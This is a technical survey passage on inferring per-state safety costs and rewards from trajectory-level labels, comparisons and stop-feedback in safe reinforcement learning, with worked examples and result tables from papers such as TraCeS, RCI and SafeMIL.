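The result depended on κ, here the share of successes among the agent's states. The classifier labeled every state a failure when κ was set too low and a success when it was set too high. Setting κ to 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept κ fixed during training, though they acknowledge that it should rise as the policy improves. A changing share would also matter for a cost learner, since better policies produce fewer unsafe states.

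They also used the method to handle states unlike any in the labelled data, a problem that correcting ρ can't solve. They trained a second classifier with the annotated states as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled, and withheld the learned reward wherever this classifier marked a state as unfamiliar. A cost learner could instead assign a cost to unfamiliar states, though this would make the agent more cautious.

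In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) compared methods including plain copying. They had 8,000 recorded episodes for each robot task, about a quarter of them successful, and used at most a few hundred of the successes as demonstrations. The table shows the average return on two of the tasks.

| How the reward was obtained | Slide | Stack Banana |
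|---|---|---|
| Copied labels used directly as rewards | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier trained on copied labels | 173 | 232 |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier that can't use early observations | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

A classifier that memorised its training data would output the copied labels, so the difference between the first two rows shows how much imperfect fitting helps. To limit memorisation, Żołna and colleagues trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled episodes and randomly distorted its inputs. The positive-unlabelled loss added 41 and 25 points.

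The correction in the fourth row instead penalises the classifier for distinguishing demonstrations from other episodes by their first ten observations, before the robot has done anything meaningful. The resulting reward was the best of the learned rewards on one task and the worst on the other, though each figure is an average of only three runs.

### Loosening the cost limit

Because the learned cost is too high, Chirra and colleagues propose adding a constant δ to the cost limit b, without changing the classifier. They tested this in Car Circle, where the overestimation bias was high. With the limit at 0 and no δ, RLSF earned an average return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run trained on the true cost. Adding δ improved performance, and larger values worked better.

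Whether the safety guarantee survives depends on the bias of the policy in question. Write B(π) for the overestimation bias of policy π. If its learned cost is at most b + δ, then

true cost of π ≤ b + δ − B(π).

The original limit is therefore guaranteed only if δ is no larger than B(π), which is unknown in advance and changes during training. The earlier policy that follows a truck has a true cost of 10 but a learned cost of 40, so with a limit of 25 it needs δ = 15. But δ = 15 also allows a policy that never follows a truck and spends 40 steps per trip in real violations.

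Training will favor the second kind of policy if violations earn more reward. The remaining, weaker guarantee is that the true cost stays within b + δ, provided the labels contain no errors in the other direction. In Car Circle, where b = 0, real violations could in principle take up all of δ.

A constant δ also can't restore information that the learned cost has lost. If every state in a 500-step trip has a learned cost of 1 and the limit is 25, no policy meets the limit until δ reaches 475, at which point every policy does. Moving the threshold is the better first step, because it lowers the cost of contaminated states and leaves hazards at cost 1.

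### Estimating the contamination rate

All the corrections except δ need ρ, or κ in its place. If the rater is attentive, the states in safe segments are known to be safe. With a constant ρ, the network's average output on such states is 1 − ρ, as long as the segments they come from were kept out of training. (On its training data, a network that memorises labels would output 1 and suggest that ρ is 0.)

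When ρ varies, this estimate is too low, because the least contaminated states appear most often in safe segments. In the three-state example, the four appearances in safe segments have an average p* of 0.65. The estimate is therefore 0.35, whereas the true average of ρ is 0.43.

Another option is to pick states that are safe by definition, such as a parked car, and measure how often they fall in unsafe segments. This doesn't need a network, but it gives the noise rate for parked cars, which may be very different from the rate for safe states while driving behind a truck.

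A small sample in which the rater marks each violation is more reliable, and the pilot in the previous section already provides one. With one safe state from each of 100 independent segments, the standard error at ρ = 0.63 is about 0.05, and an error of that size moves the threshold by only 0.024. At ρ = 0.99 the standard error is 0.01, as large as 1 − ρ, so the estimate is almost useless.

Natarajan and colleagues chose the noise rates in their experiments by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Choosing the threshold by agreement with the copied labels would undo the correction. In the 100-step example, a cost function that marks every state as unsafe matches 63% of the copied labels, while the correct cost function matches only 38%. Comparing whole segments works better, because the correct cost function then matches all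 of the rater's labels, while the one that marks every state as unsafe still matches 63%.

Their methods also seemed to work well when given the wrong noise rates. But in that test both classes had the same true noise rate, so the best threshold was 1/2 regardless of the amount of noise. The test is therefore weak evidence that the methods tolerate wrong rates under one-sided noise, where the best threshold depends on ρ.

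### When the rate varies from state to state

In the driving example, the parking space has ρ = 0.3 and the position behind the truck has ρ = 0.95, so their p* values are 0.7 and 0.05. A designer who estimates ρ from parked cars sets the threshold at 0.35, and the position behind the truck still gets cost 1. To get both right, the threshold has to be below 0.05, but then any hazard that the rater misses 5% of the time gets cost 0.

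If the designer assumes ρ = 0.63, every safe state with a lower noise rate has p* above 1 − 0.63, so its unbiased loss falls without limit. With a constant ρ this happened by chance, but when the rate varies between states, more data won't prevent it.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a corrected loss in which each example has its own noise rates. It reduces to the 2013 loss when the rates are constant. However, ρ(s) is hard to estimate for each state. A marked sample dense enough to estimate the noise rate for the position behind the truck would already show that the position is safe, so the correction would add little there.

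We can't estimate the missing rates from the copied labels. A state with p* = 0.1 could be a safe state with ρ = 0.9 or a hazard that the rater overlooks one time in ten. Both produce the same distribution of labels, so more data can't distinguish them.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on learning under this kind of ambiguity. The limit depends on the region where the best classifier for the noisy labels disagrees with the best one for the true labels. With copied any-violation labels and an attentive rater, this region consists of the safe states with ρ above 1/2. If it can contain a share ε of the states, no learning method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 for every possible pattern of noise. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. *Binary Classification with Instance and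 Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level.

The corrections can still help. In the 100-step example, a threshold of 0.185 classifies every state correctly, while ignoring the noise gets 99% of them wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every pattern of noise, including one in which states with an output of 0.37 are hazards that the rater overlooks 37% of the time. Ruling out that pattern requires outside knowledge that the rater seldom misses a violation. The improvement comes from that knowledge, and if it is wrong, the corrected cost function can be more dangerous than the uncorrected one.

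Other methods try to find the mislabelled examples without estimating any rates, and recent results for them are mixed. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compares two of them with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Co-Teaching trains two networks together, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other learns from. DivideMix treats the examples that look mislabelled as unlabelled. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training on labels from imperfect classifiers.

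| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Co-Teaching gained one to three points, and DivideMix did worse than ignoring the noise did at every noise level. Neither method uses the fact that the errors in copied labels go in one direction. Both would also tend to discard a rare hazard that resembles the safe states around it, because its "unsafe" label looks like a mistake.

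## Losses that fit the trajectory label directly

The corrections in the previous section repair errors that come from copying a segment's label to each of its states. Another approach avoids those errors by not labeling individual states. The network still produces an output for each state, but the loss combines the outputs for a whole segment into one prediction and compares it with the rater's label.

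A practical drawback of such losses, as *PriorBoost* (2024) points out, is that all members of a bag have to be in the same training batch. If each 500-step drive has one label, each term of the loss requires 500 network outputs.

### The likelihood in log space

Chirra and colleagues replaced the likelihood loss because its gradient vanished or exploded. Careful arithmetic and a better starting point might have prevented much of this instability.

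1. Let the network output a score z for each state, and compute log p directly as −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
2. Add these values over the segment. The sum x equals log P, which stays representable even when P itself rounds to 0.
3. For a safe segment, use the loss −x.
4. For an unsafe segment, use −log(1 − eˣ). When x is close to 0, compute 1 − eˣ with the library function expm1, which keeps the small difference from rounding to 0.
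5. Before training, set the bias of the network's last layer so that p starts near 1, for instance at 0.999.

The first four steps deal with rounding, which *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) also names as a practical problem of noisy-or. Only step 5 deals with the vanishing slope. The table gives the size of the total slope for a 500-step segment when all the scores move together, as they roughly do at the start of training.

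| Starting p | P | Total slope, unsafe segment | Total slope, safe segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴⁹ | 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.033 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

If p starts at 0.5, only the safe segments have any effect, whereas at 0.999 safe and unsafe segments have similar effects. The effects balance exactly when P equals the fraction of segments that are safe, so if half are safe, the best starting value is p = 0.9986. This suggests that the collapse was partly due to numerics and initialisation, but the argument is based on the formulas, not on an experiment.

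The speech experiments give a reason for caution about noisy-or. Wang and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 3,000 to keep it training, compared with 0.3 for the highest-frame method, and it still failed. They attributed the failure to the accumulation of small probabilities and to noisy-or's treatment of neighbouring frames as independent. In one recording, a network wrongly detected a sound in seven consecutive frames, with a probability above 0.999 in each. Under the highest-frame method, this counted as one mistake, with a loss of about 15.5. Under noisy-or, it would have counted seven times, for a loss of at least 48, so the noisy-or network learned to avoid confident detections. In the safety setting, the same penalty applies to false alarms in safe segments. Copying the trajectory label to each state doesn't avoid the penalty, because the surrogate loss and the likelihood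 loss are identical for safe segments.

### Pooling by maximum or attention

Maximum pooling is a simpler way to combine the outputs. It takes the largest u in the segment as the probability that the segment is unsafe, where u = 1 − p is the estimated probability that a state is unsafe. This follows the any-violation rule and, unlike noisy-or, doesn't let small probabilities accumulate.

The drawback is that only one state per segment receives a correction. If a drive contains both a cut-in and a stretch of tailgating, and the cut-in already has the highest u, the tailgating gets no correction from that drive. The network can still learn about tailgating from drives in which it is the only violation, if there are any.

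Attention pooling instead takes a weighted average of the u values, with weights that another part of the network learns. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) tested both methods on recordings of vehicles and warning sounds. The networks trained on about 50,000 ten-second clips, labelled with which sounds occurred but not when, and their predictions were then checked second by second. In the table, precision is the share of flagged seconds that contain the sound, and recall is the share of the sound's seconds that the network flags.

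| Pooling | Precision | Recall | F1 for seconds | F1 for whole clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 49.0% | 27.7% | 35.4 | 45.3 |
| Plain average | 36.0% | 48.5% | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Average weighted by u | 45.6% | 42.0% | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Average weighted by eᵘ | 38.2% | 48.6% | 42.8 | 48.5 |
| Attention | 36.8% | 44.2% | 40.1 | 49.2 |

Maximum pooling missed almost three quarters of the seconds it should have flagged. In a cost function, these would be hazards with cost 0. The plain average flagged too many seconds, and nearly two thirds of those it flagged were wrong. Like copying, it raises the prediction for every instance in a positive bag, regardless of what the instance looks like.

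Attention also flagged too much, because training doesn't have to lower u in the suspicious frames of a clip without the sound. It can instead lower the clip's prediction by moving weight away from those frames, which leaves their u values high. A cost learner trained this way could flag states in segments that the rater called safe, even though safe labels are the only ones that give the status of every state. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also warns that attention weights aren't tied to the any-violation rule, which can lead to degenerate solutions.

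The weights themselves can't serve as costs either. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) presents high weights as a guide to the positive instances in a positive bag. But the weights add up to 1 in every bag, so some states in a perfectly safe drive also get high weights.

The average weighted by u had the best balance, though its lead was small. If y is its prediction for an unsafe segment, training raises every u above y/2 and lowers every u below it, so the states separate into two groups. This assigns credit within a segment, which copying the label does not do. With a larger network and 2 million training clips, the plain average had a slightly higher F1 for seconds than the weighted average (46.8 against 45.4), and maximum pooling improved to 42.2.

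These networks also process each frame together with its neighbours, so a correction to one frame affects the ones around it. A cost function that processes one state at a time benefits less, and maximum pooling would probably do worse with such a function.

### TraCeS: one factor per step

Both the likelihood loss and maximum pooling assume the any-violation rule. TraCeS can also fit over-budget labels, because the effect of a step may depend on everything before it.

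Write Qₜ for the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after step t. For a trajectory of T steps,

Q_T = Q₁ × (Q₂/Q₁) × (Q₃/Q₂) × … × (Q_T/Q_T₋₁),

since everything except the last Q cancels. Low and colleagues treat each ratio as the contribution of one step. If Q goes 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.10, the factors are 0.98, 0.99, 0.10 and 1, so the third step gets nearly all the blame.

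The network produces the factors directly, in five steps.

1. A small recurrent network reads each state and updates a summary of the trajectory so far.
2. A second network compares the summary before and after the step, and outputs the parameters of a log-normal distribution.
3. The method draws a number U from this distribution and uses −U as the logarithm of the factor. U is always positive, so the factor lies between 0 and 1.
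4. It raises any logarithm below −7 to −7, so no factor is smaller than about 0.0009. This keeps the sums and gradients stable. A looser limit of −10 also worked in the four tasks where Low and colleagues tried it.
5. It adds the logarithms up to each labelled checkpoint and fits the total to the label with cross-entropy.

The summary makes over-budget labels possible. With a limit of 25, a good estimator can give the first 25 unsafe steps factors near 1 and the 26th a factor near 0, even if all 26 look the same. A network that reads only the current state would have to give all 26 the same factor.

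No factor can exceed 1, so Q can never rise. Low and colleagues state this as an assumption that violations are irreversible. The assumption holds for the cases they have in mind, such as crashing, entering a forbidden region or exceeding a cumulative budget. It fails for a limit on average speed, because a driver who starts too fast can bring the average down later. It also fails if the rater forgives a near-miss once the driver has slowed down.

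### From factors to a constraint

The cost limit is unknown in TraCeS, so the method requires that at least a share d of the policy's trajectories be acceptable, and Low and colleagues set d = 0.9. In terms of the estimator, the average of Q_T must be at least d. Standard solvers require a sum, but Q_T is a product.

Jensen's inequality provides one. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the requirement holds whenever the average of log Q_T is at least log d. If the cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, this condition becomes

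E[Σₜ cost of step t] ≤ −log d.

With d = 0.9, the new limit is 0.105, and the constraint has the standard form.

The new constraint can be much stricter than the original. Suppose 10% of a policy's trajectories contain one obvious violation, which gets the maximum cost of 7, and the rest have no learned cost. The policy meets the original requirement, but its average learned cost is 0.7, almost seven times the limit. The new constraint would allow such violations in only 1.5% of trajectories.

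Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is at most the variance of Q_T divided by 2ε², where ε is the smallest value Q_T can take. After 1,000 steps, the limit of −7 per step guarantees only that ε is at least e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful numerically. They describe it as a worst-case diagnostic. The error is on the cautious side if the estimator predicts the rater's labels well. Before policy training, the estimator predicted between 89% and 97% of held-out labels correctly.

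The learned cost also depends on the history, so the policy and the network that predicts future costs both need the summary as an extra input. In the two tasks that Low and colleagues timed, training took only about 4% longer than with PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost.

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with a more direct model of the over-budget rule. Without using a summary, this model learns a limit and a non-negative cost for each state. It passes the limit minus the total cost through the logistic function to get the probability that a trajectory is acceptable. But adding the same constant to the limit and to every trajectory's total leaves the predictions unchanged. In episodes of equal length, the model can therefore assign a small cost to every harmless step and raise the limit to match. Low and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity contributed to the erratic policies they got from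 this model.

### Does TraCeS find the violation?

The simulated tasks have a known true cost, so Low and colleagues could check which steps get a high learned cost. They averaged the learned cost over windows of five steps and compared each window with the whole trajectory. In Walker2d, Ant, BallRun and CarRun, the learned cost was clearly higher than average around the step where the total true cost passed 25, and below average at steps with a true cost of 0.

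Much of this precision came from the labels, because the standard set-up has checkpoints every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 steps in BallRun and CarRun. Low and colleagues don't report these measurements for estimators trained on one label per trajectory, a problem that is harder and closer to copying.

The peak also marks only the step that used up the budget. The true cost function assigns the same cost to all 26 unsafe steps, while a perfect TraCeS estimator could assign cost only to the last. Low and colleagues say that the learned costs are surrogates for control and don't recover the hidden cost function. Finding out which moments of a drive were dangerous would require a different method.

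### Return decomposition

If the rater gives each trajectory a numerical score G, such as a total reward, the natural model is a sum. Return decomposition looks for a value r̂ for each state such that the values add up to the score, by minimising

(G − Σₜ r̂(sₜ))²

over the labelled trajectories. The idea became prominent in 2019 with RUDDER, a method that works slightly differently. RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final score from the trajectory so far, and gives each step the change in the prediction.

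*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) reports a large difference between adding up step values and taking differences of predictions. Its five simulated tasks have rewards that depend on the past, for instance on whether the agent has already picked up a key. In the key task, the differencing network predicted the totals slightly better than a recurrent network that summed its step values (squared error of 0.36 against 0.49), but its errors on single steps were five times as large. In a moon-landing task, it again predicted the totals better, but its errors on single steps were about thirteen times as large.

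Early and colleagues think this happens because the differencing network never computes step rewards during training, so training does not improve them. A program generated their labels, which gave the exact total, so the experiment tested favourable conditions.

A sum of state costs fits a yes-or-no label less well. Under the any-violation rule, a segment with one hazard and a segment with two both have the label 1. If the hazards are identical, each would need a cost of 1 to match the first label and 1/2 to match the second. Least squares on these two segments gives a cost of 0.6, so the predicted sums are 0.6 and 1.2 instead of 1.

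### Redistributing the cost of a stopped episode

This conflict disappears if every recording ends at its first violation. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (August 2026) uses such data. A safety monitor halts each episode at the first unsafe step, and the paper's term for this is stop-feedback. The agent must then learn from a fixed set of recordings, without asking for more labels.

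The method, RCI, follows RUDDER. A recurrent network learns to predict whether an episode will end in a violation, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to 1 for a halted episode and 0 for a safe one. For example, if the prediction goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and the monitor then halts the episode, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and the correction raises the last one to 0.6.

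Unlike the costs in TraCeS, these costs can be negative. If a car gets dangerously close to another and then backs off, the prediction rises and then falls, so the negative cost of backing off offsets the earlier positive cost. Copying the trajectory label to every state would penalise backing off if a violation came later.

Since the totals don't change, a policy that met the limit before still meets it, and the best policy stays the same. The paper proves this for any predictor, however bad, so the theorem can't show that the costs are on useful steps. Even a network that always predicts 0 satisfies it, because the correction then puts the entire cost back on the last step. The proof also sums costs without discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, moving a cost 20 steps earlier makes it count about 22% more.

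Stop-feedback contains more information than a label for the whole trajectory. If the monitor is reliable, every step before the halt was safe and the last one was not, so the 0-or-1 cost of each recorded step is known. RCI adds a cost to the steps that lead up to the violation, so that training doesn't depend on one rare signal at the end.

The experiments used a simulated motorway, where coming too close to another vehicle counts as unsafe, and a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Each had 5,000 recorded episodes. One baseline assigned the whole cost to the last step. Another added two classifier outputs. The first was for whether a state appears in any unsafe trajectory, which is a label copied from the trajectory to its states, and the second was for whether the episode ended at that state.

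RCI reduced violation rates by a factor of about five in the two tasks. On the motorway, it had a lower violation rate than both baselines, and its learned cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, while the classifier's was high only close to the violation. RCI kept its advantage when the recordings came from random driving. It was also more robust than the baselines when the researchers moved the halting point by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the labels.

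The motorway test found no significant loss of reward compared with a policy that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with so few training runs it could easily have missed a moderate loss. For each method, the researchers reported the trained policy with the fewest violations, so all the rates look better than those of a typical run. They warn that RCI finds situations that tend to precede violations rather than the actions that cause them. States that merely accompany danger can therefore still get a cost, as they do with copying.

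### What copying adds to the loss

With squared error, there is an exact relation between copying and fitting the aggregate. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, study bags of k examples whose label ȳ is the average of the individual values. If f₁ to fₖ are the predictions and f̄ is their average, then

average of (ȳ − fᵢ)² = (ȳ − f̄)² + variance of the predictions within the bag.

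The left side is the instance-level loss, which uses the copied labels. The first term on the right is the bag-level loss, which compares only the averages. Copying labels is therefore equivalent to fitting the aggregate while penalizing any difference between the predictions within a bag. A cost learner trained this way is penalized for giving the cut-in a different cost from the 499 steps around it.

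Such a penalty makes the estimates more stable and also biases them. Javanmard and colleagues calculate both effects for a linear model with independent random features and randomly composed bags. Let ψ be the number of examples per feature and σ² the variance of the noise in the individual values. For large data sets,

- fitting the aggregate has no bias and a variance of σ²/(ψ/k − 1),
- copying has a squared bias of (1 − 1/k)(1 + (2 − ψ)/(k(ψ − 1))) and a variance of σ²/(k(ψ − 1)).

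The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, scaled so that always predicting 0 has an error of 1. The table shows this error for bags of ten and σ² = 1.

| Bag labels per feature | Error, fitting the aggregate | Error, copying | Part of copying's error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Copying has lower error than fitting the aggregate when labels are scarce, but only because fitting the aggregate does so badly there. Almost all of copying's error is bias, so more labels hardly reduce it. With ten labels per feature, copying is better only if the noise variance exceeds about 7.4.

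With plenty of data, copying shrinks every coefficient to 1/k of its true value, which gives a squared bias of (1 − 1/k)², or 0.81 for bags of ten. The predictions end up far too close together, but the bias does less harm than this because they are still in the right order. This agrees with Doran and Ray's result that copying can rank states well and still need a different threshold. The formulas don't apply to safety labels, because an any-violation label is not an average and the states in a drive are not independent.

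Javanmard and colleagues also tried intermediate losses, which multiply the variance penalty by a weight between 0 and 1, when training a neural network to predict Boston house prices. The best weight was 0 (the pure bag-level loss) for bags of 80 homes, 1 (copying) for bags of 240, and between the two for intermediate sizes. The data set has only 506 entries, so bags of 240 leave about two labels to learn from.

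Return decomposition has a version of the same trade-off. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, wanted to avoid processing all T steps of a trajectory for every label. Their method draws K steps at random, adds up their values, multiplies by T/K and fits the result to the score. They prove that, on average, this adds a penalty to the loss equal to T² times the variance of the step values within the trajectory, multiplied by

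(1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

At K = T the factor is 0, and the method fits the exact sum. At K = 1 the factor is 1, and the method copies an equal share of the score to every step. With the default K = 64 and trajectories of 1,000 steps, the factor is about 0.015.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running tasks, where the agent learned its total reward only at the end of an episode. It usually produced better final policies than a method that gave each step the normalised score of its trajectory. Results got worse in most tasks when they subtracted the variance penalty and fitted the sum alone. They explain that many different step values fit the scores equally well, because there are far fewer scores than steps, and that the penalty favours the smoother ones. Larger values of K generally worked better, but raising K above 64 helped little except in HalfCheetah,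 the task with the longest episodes.

These were numerical scores, which contain more information than binary labels. Even more sets of step values fit binary labels, so a small variance penalty could be at least as useful with them. A designer can add this penalty to the likelihood loss or to TraCeS and choose its weight by how well the model predicts the labels of held-out segments.

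## Learning from comparisons and graded ratings

So far, each label has applied to a single segment and has usually been "safe" or "unsafe". Raters can also compare two segments and pick the better one, or give a segment a grade such as "bad", "OK" or "good". Most methods for this kind of feedback fit a sum of state scores, as return decomposition does. They don't copy a segment's label to each of its states, but they still have to divide the segment's score among those states.

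### Fitting comparisons with summed scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A network gives each state a score. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the scores in the two segments, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the rater prefers the first segment as

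P = 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

The loss is −log P if the rater chose the first segment and −log(1 − P) if the rater chose the second. For a tie, it is the average of the two. *B-Pref* (2021) describes this as binary classification, but the network classifies pairs of segments, not states.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. A single comparison can then add at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Without this change, one careless answer about a very unequal pair could dominate training.

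With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a script, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The paper suggests this may be because the learned reward is positive for any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. When the method learns costs, the same effect gives a safe state a high cost if a violation typically follows it.

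### Every state in a segment gets the same correction

Suppose the rater prefers the first segment. The slope of −log P is −(1 − P) with respect to S₁ and 1 − P with respect to S₂. Since each S is a plain sum, every state score in a segment has the same slope as the sum. If a state appears n₁ times in the first segment and n₂ times in the second, the slope for its score is

−(1 − P)(n₁ − n₂).

If a 50-step clip with a cut-in loses a comparison to a clip without one, training lowers the scores of all 50 steps by the same amount, apart from differences introduced by the network. The cut-in gets a lower score than the steps around it only because steps like those also appear in winning clips. As with copied labels, credit assignment depends entirely on how states recur across clips.

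However, the factor 1 − P shrinks once the network predicts the comparison correctly. If the cut-in's score is already low enough for the network to predict that its clip lost, the other 49 scores hardly change, whereas the surrogate loss would keep pushing all 49 towards "unsafe".

Comparing single frames instead of clips would remove the credit assignment problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that it would take significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Comparing two clips was more informative than comparing two frames, though less informative per frame. People also needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip.

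### Different state scores can fit the same comparisons

Suppose every segment has two states, an approach (A or B) followed by a manoeuvre (C or D). The table shows two sets of state scores and the sums they produce.

| | A | B | C | D | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set | 6 | 5 | −4 | −5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sums are identical, so both sets predict the same answer to every comparison of such segments, and more of these comparisons can't distinguish them. But the two sets would train very different policies, because the first ranks C above B and the second ranks B nine points above C. A car that keeps approaching and never starts the manoeuvre could collect 5 points per step under the second set and none under the first.

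Adding a constant to every score also leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread. This is acceptable for rewards in episodes of fixed length, but a cost limit of 25 makes sense only if harmless states have a cost of 0. Comparisons can't establish this zero point, because a rater who prefers one drive to another may be choosing between two safe drives or two dangerous ones.

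Limits of this kind are common in reward learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even unlimited trajectories from a policy determine its reward only up to certain transformations. A later section covers how much learned state scores vary in practice.

### Copying the result of a comparison

Comparisons can also be reduced to state classification by labelling every state in the preferred segment 1 and every state in the other segment 0. The problem is clearest when the two segments are nearly the same, because nearly identical states then get opposite labels.

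In this example, ten-step driving clips share nine steps of ordinary cruising and differ only in how the car overtakes. It leaves a gap of 40 metres, 35 metres or half a metre, or it collides. The rater first prefers 40 metres to 35, and half a metre to the collision. In a third comparison, the rater prefers 35 metres to half a metre. The table shows the share of 1s among the labels copied to each state, which is what a classifier would learn.

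| State | After two comparisons | After three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising (nine steps) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40-metre gap | 1 | 1 |
| 35-metre gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half-metre gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 |

The labels on the cruising steps cancel, so nine tenths of the copied labels contain no information about the difference. The remaining labels are misleading. After two comparisons, the classifier gives the near miss the best possible score and the harmless 35-metre gap the worst, and the third comparison only makes the two scores equal.

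The Bradley-Terry loss handles this better. The cruising steps cancel in S₁ − S₂, and after two comparisons the loss does not determine how the 35-metre and half-metre gaps compare. With the third comparison, any scores that fit all the answers rank the four ways of overtaking correctly.

Copying trajectory labels to states in effect gives each state a win rate, which depends on how strong its opponents were. Bradley-Terry scores account for the opponents' strength, as Elo ratings do in chess. Christiano and colleagues also draw this analogy.

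The cancelling labels can also do harm. Suppose cruising has appeared in ten winning clips and no losing ones, so its share of 1s is 1. Ten near-ties between clips that both contain cruising would add ten 1s and ten 0s, lowering the share to 20/30, or 0.67, although the rater has expressed no new opinion about cruising.

### SafeMIL: comparing averages of two sets

Individual trajectories don't have to be compared if one set is known to be worse on average. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn high reward but violate the constraint, and 200 unlabelled ones that mix good and bad behaviour. In driving, these could be recordings of accidents and of ordinary traffic. The method learns a cost ĉ between 0 and 1 for each state, as follows.

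1. Draw a bag of K = 128 short pieces, each five or ten steps long, from the non-preferred set, and another bag from the unlabelled set.
2. Add up the discounted costs in each piece and average over the pieces in each bag. Call the results S_N and S_U.
3. Minimise the Bradley-Terry loss −log[1/(1 + e^−(S_N − S_U))], which is small when the non-preferred bag has the higher score.
4. Train a policy to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, giving more weight to those with a low learned cost.

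The bags contain pieces of many trajectories, so the bag-level comparison does not locate the violation within a trajectory. In fact, with large bags the loss comes close to copying. Let d_N(s) and d_U(s) be the frequencies of state s in the two sets. If we ignore discounting, S_N − S_U is then nearly proportional to

Σ ĉ(s) × [d_N(s) − d_U(s)].

If ĉ can vary freely for each state, the loss is lowest when ĉ approaches 1 for states that are more common in the non-preferred set and 0 for states that are more common in the unlabelled set. A classifier trained on copied labels, with equal sampling from the two sets, gives the same costs when its output is thresholded at 1/2.

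The formula also shows that the method tolerates some mislabelling. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is good and the rest resemble the non-preferred set, the bracket equals α[d_N(s) − d_G(s)], where d_G(s) is the frequency of state s in the good trajectories. A small α makes these differences smaller and harder to learn, but doesn't change their sign. A harmless five-step piece of a bad drive is also mislabelled, but its states still get a low cost if they are more common in good drives than in non-preferred ones.

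Burnwal and colleagues argue instead that a bag of K unlabelled trajectories almost certainly contains at least one good one when K is large. The probability is 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 99.9% for α = 5% and K = 128. They conclude that the non-preferred bag has the higher score, assuming that all non-preferred trajectories cost about the same. Without that assumption the argument is weak, because one good trajectory among 128 changes the average by less than 1% of the cost gap between good and non-preferred trajectories, and ordinary variation in the other trajectories' costs could easily be larger.

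The experiments cover three tasks with speed limits and three navigation tasks. The table shows each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs, so lower is better. SafeDICE trains a state classifier on copied labels. T-REX-WBC uses the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of single pieces.

| Task | Plain imitation | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
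| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method in the speed-limit tasks, and its return was close to that of the reference policy. In PointCircle2, however, its excess cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC. Its large lead over SafeDICE may come partly from how the two methods use their learned costs to train the policy, so it is not clear evidence against copying.

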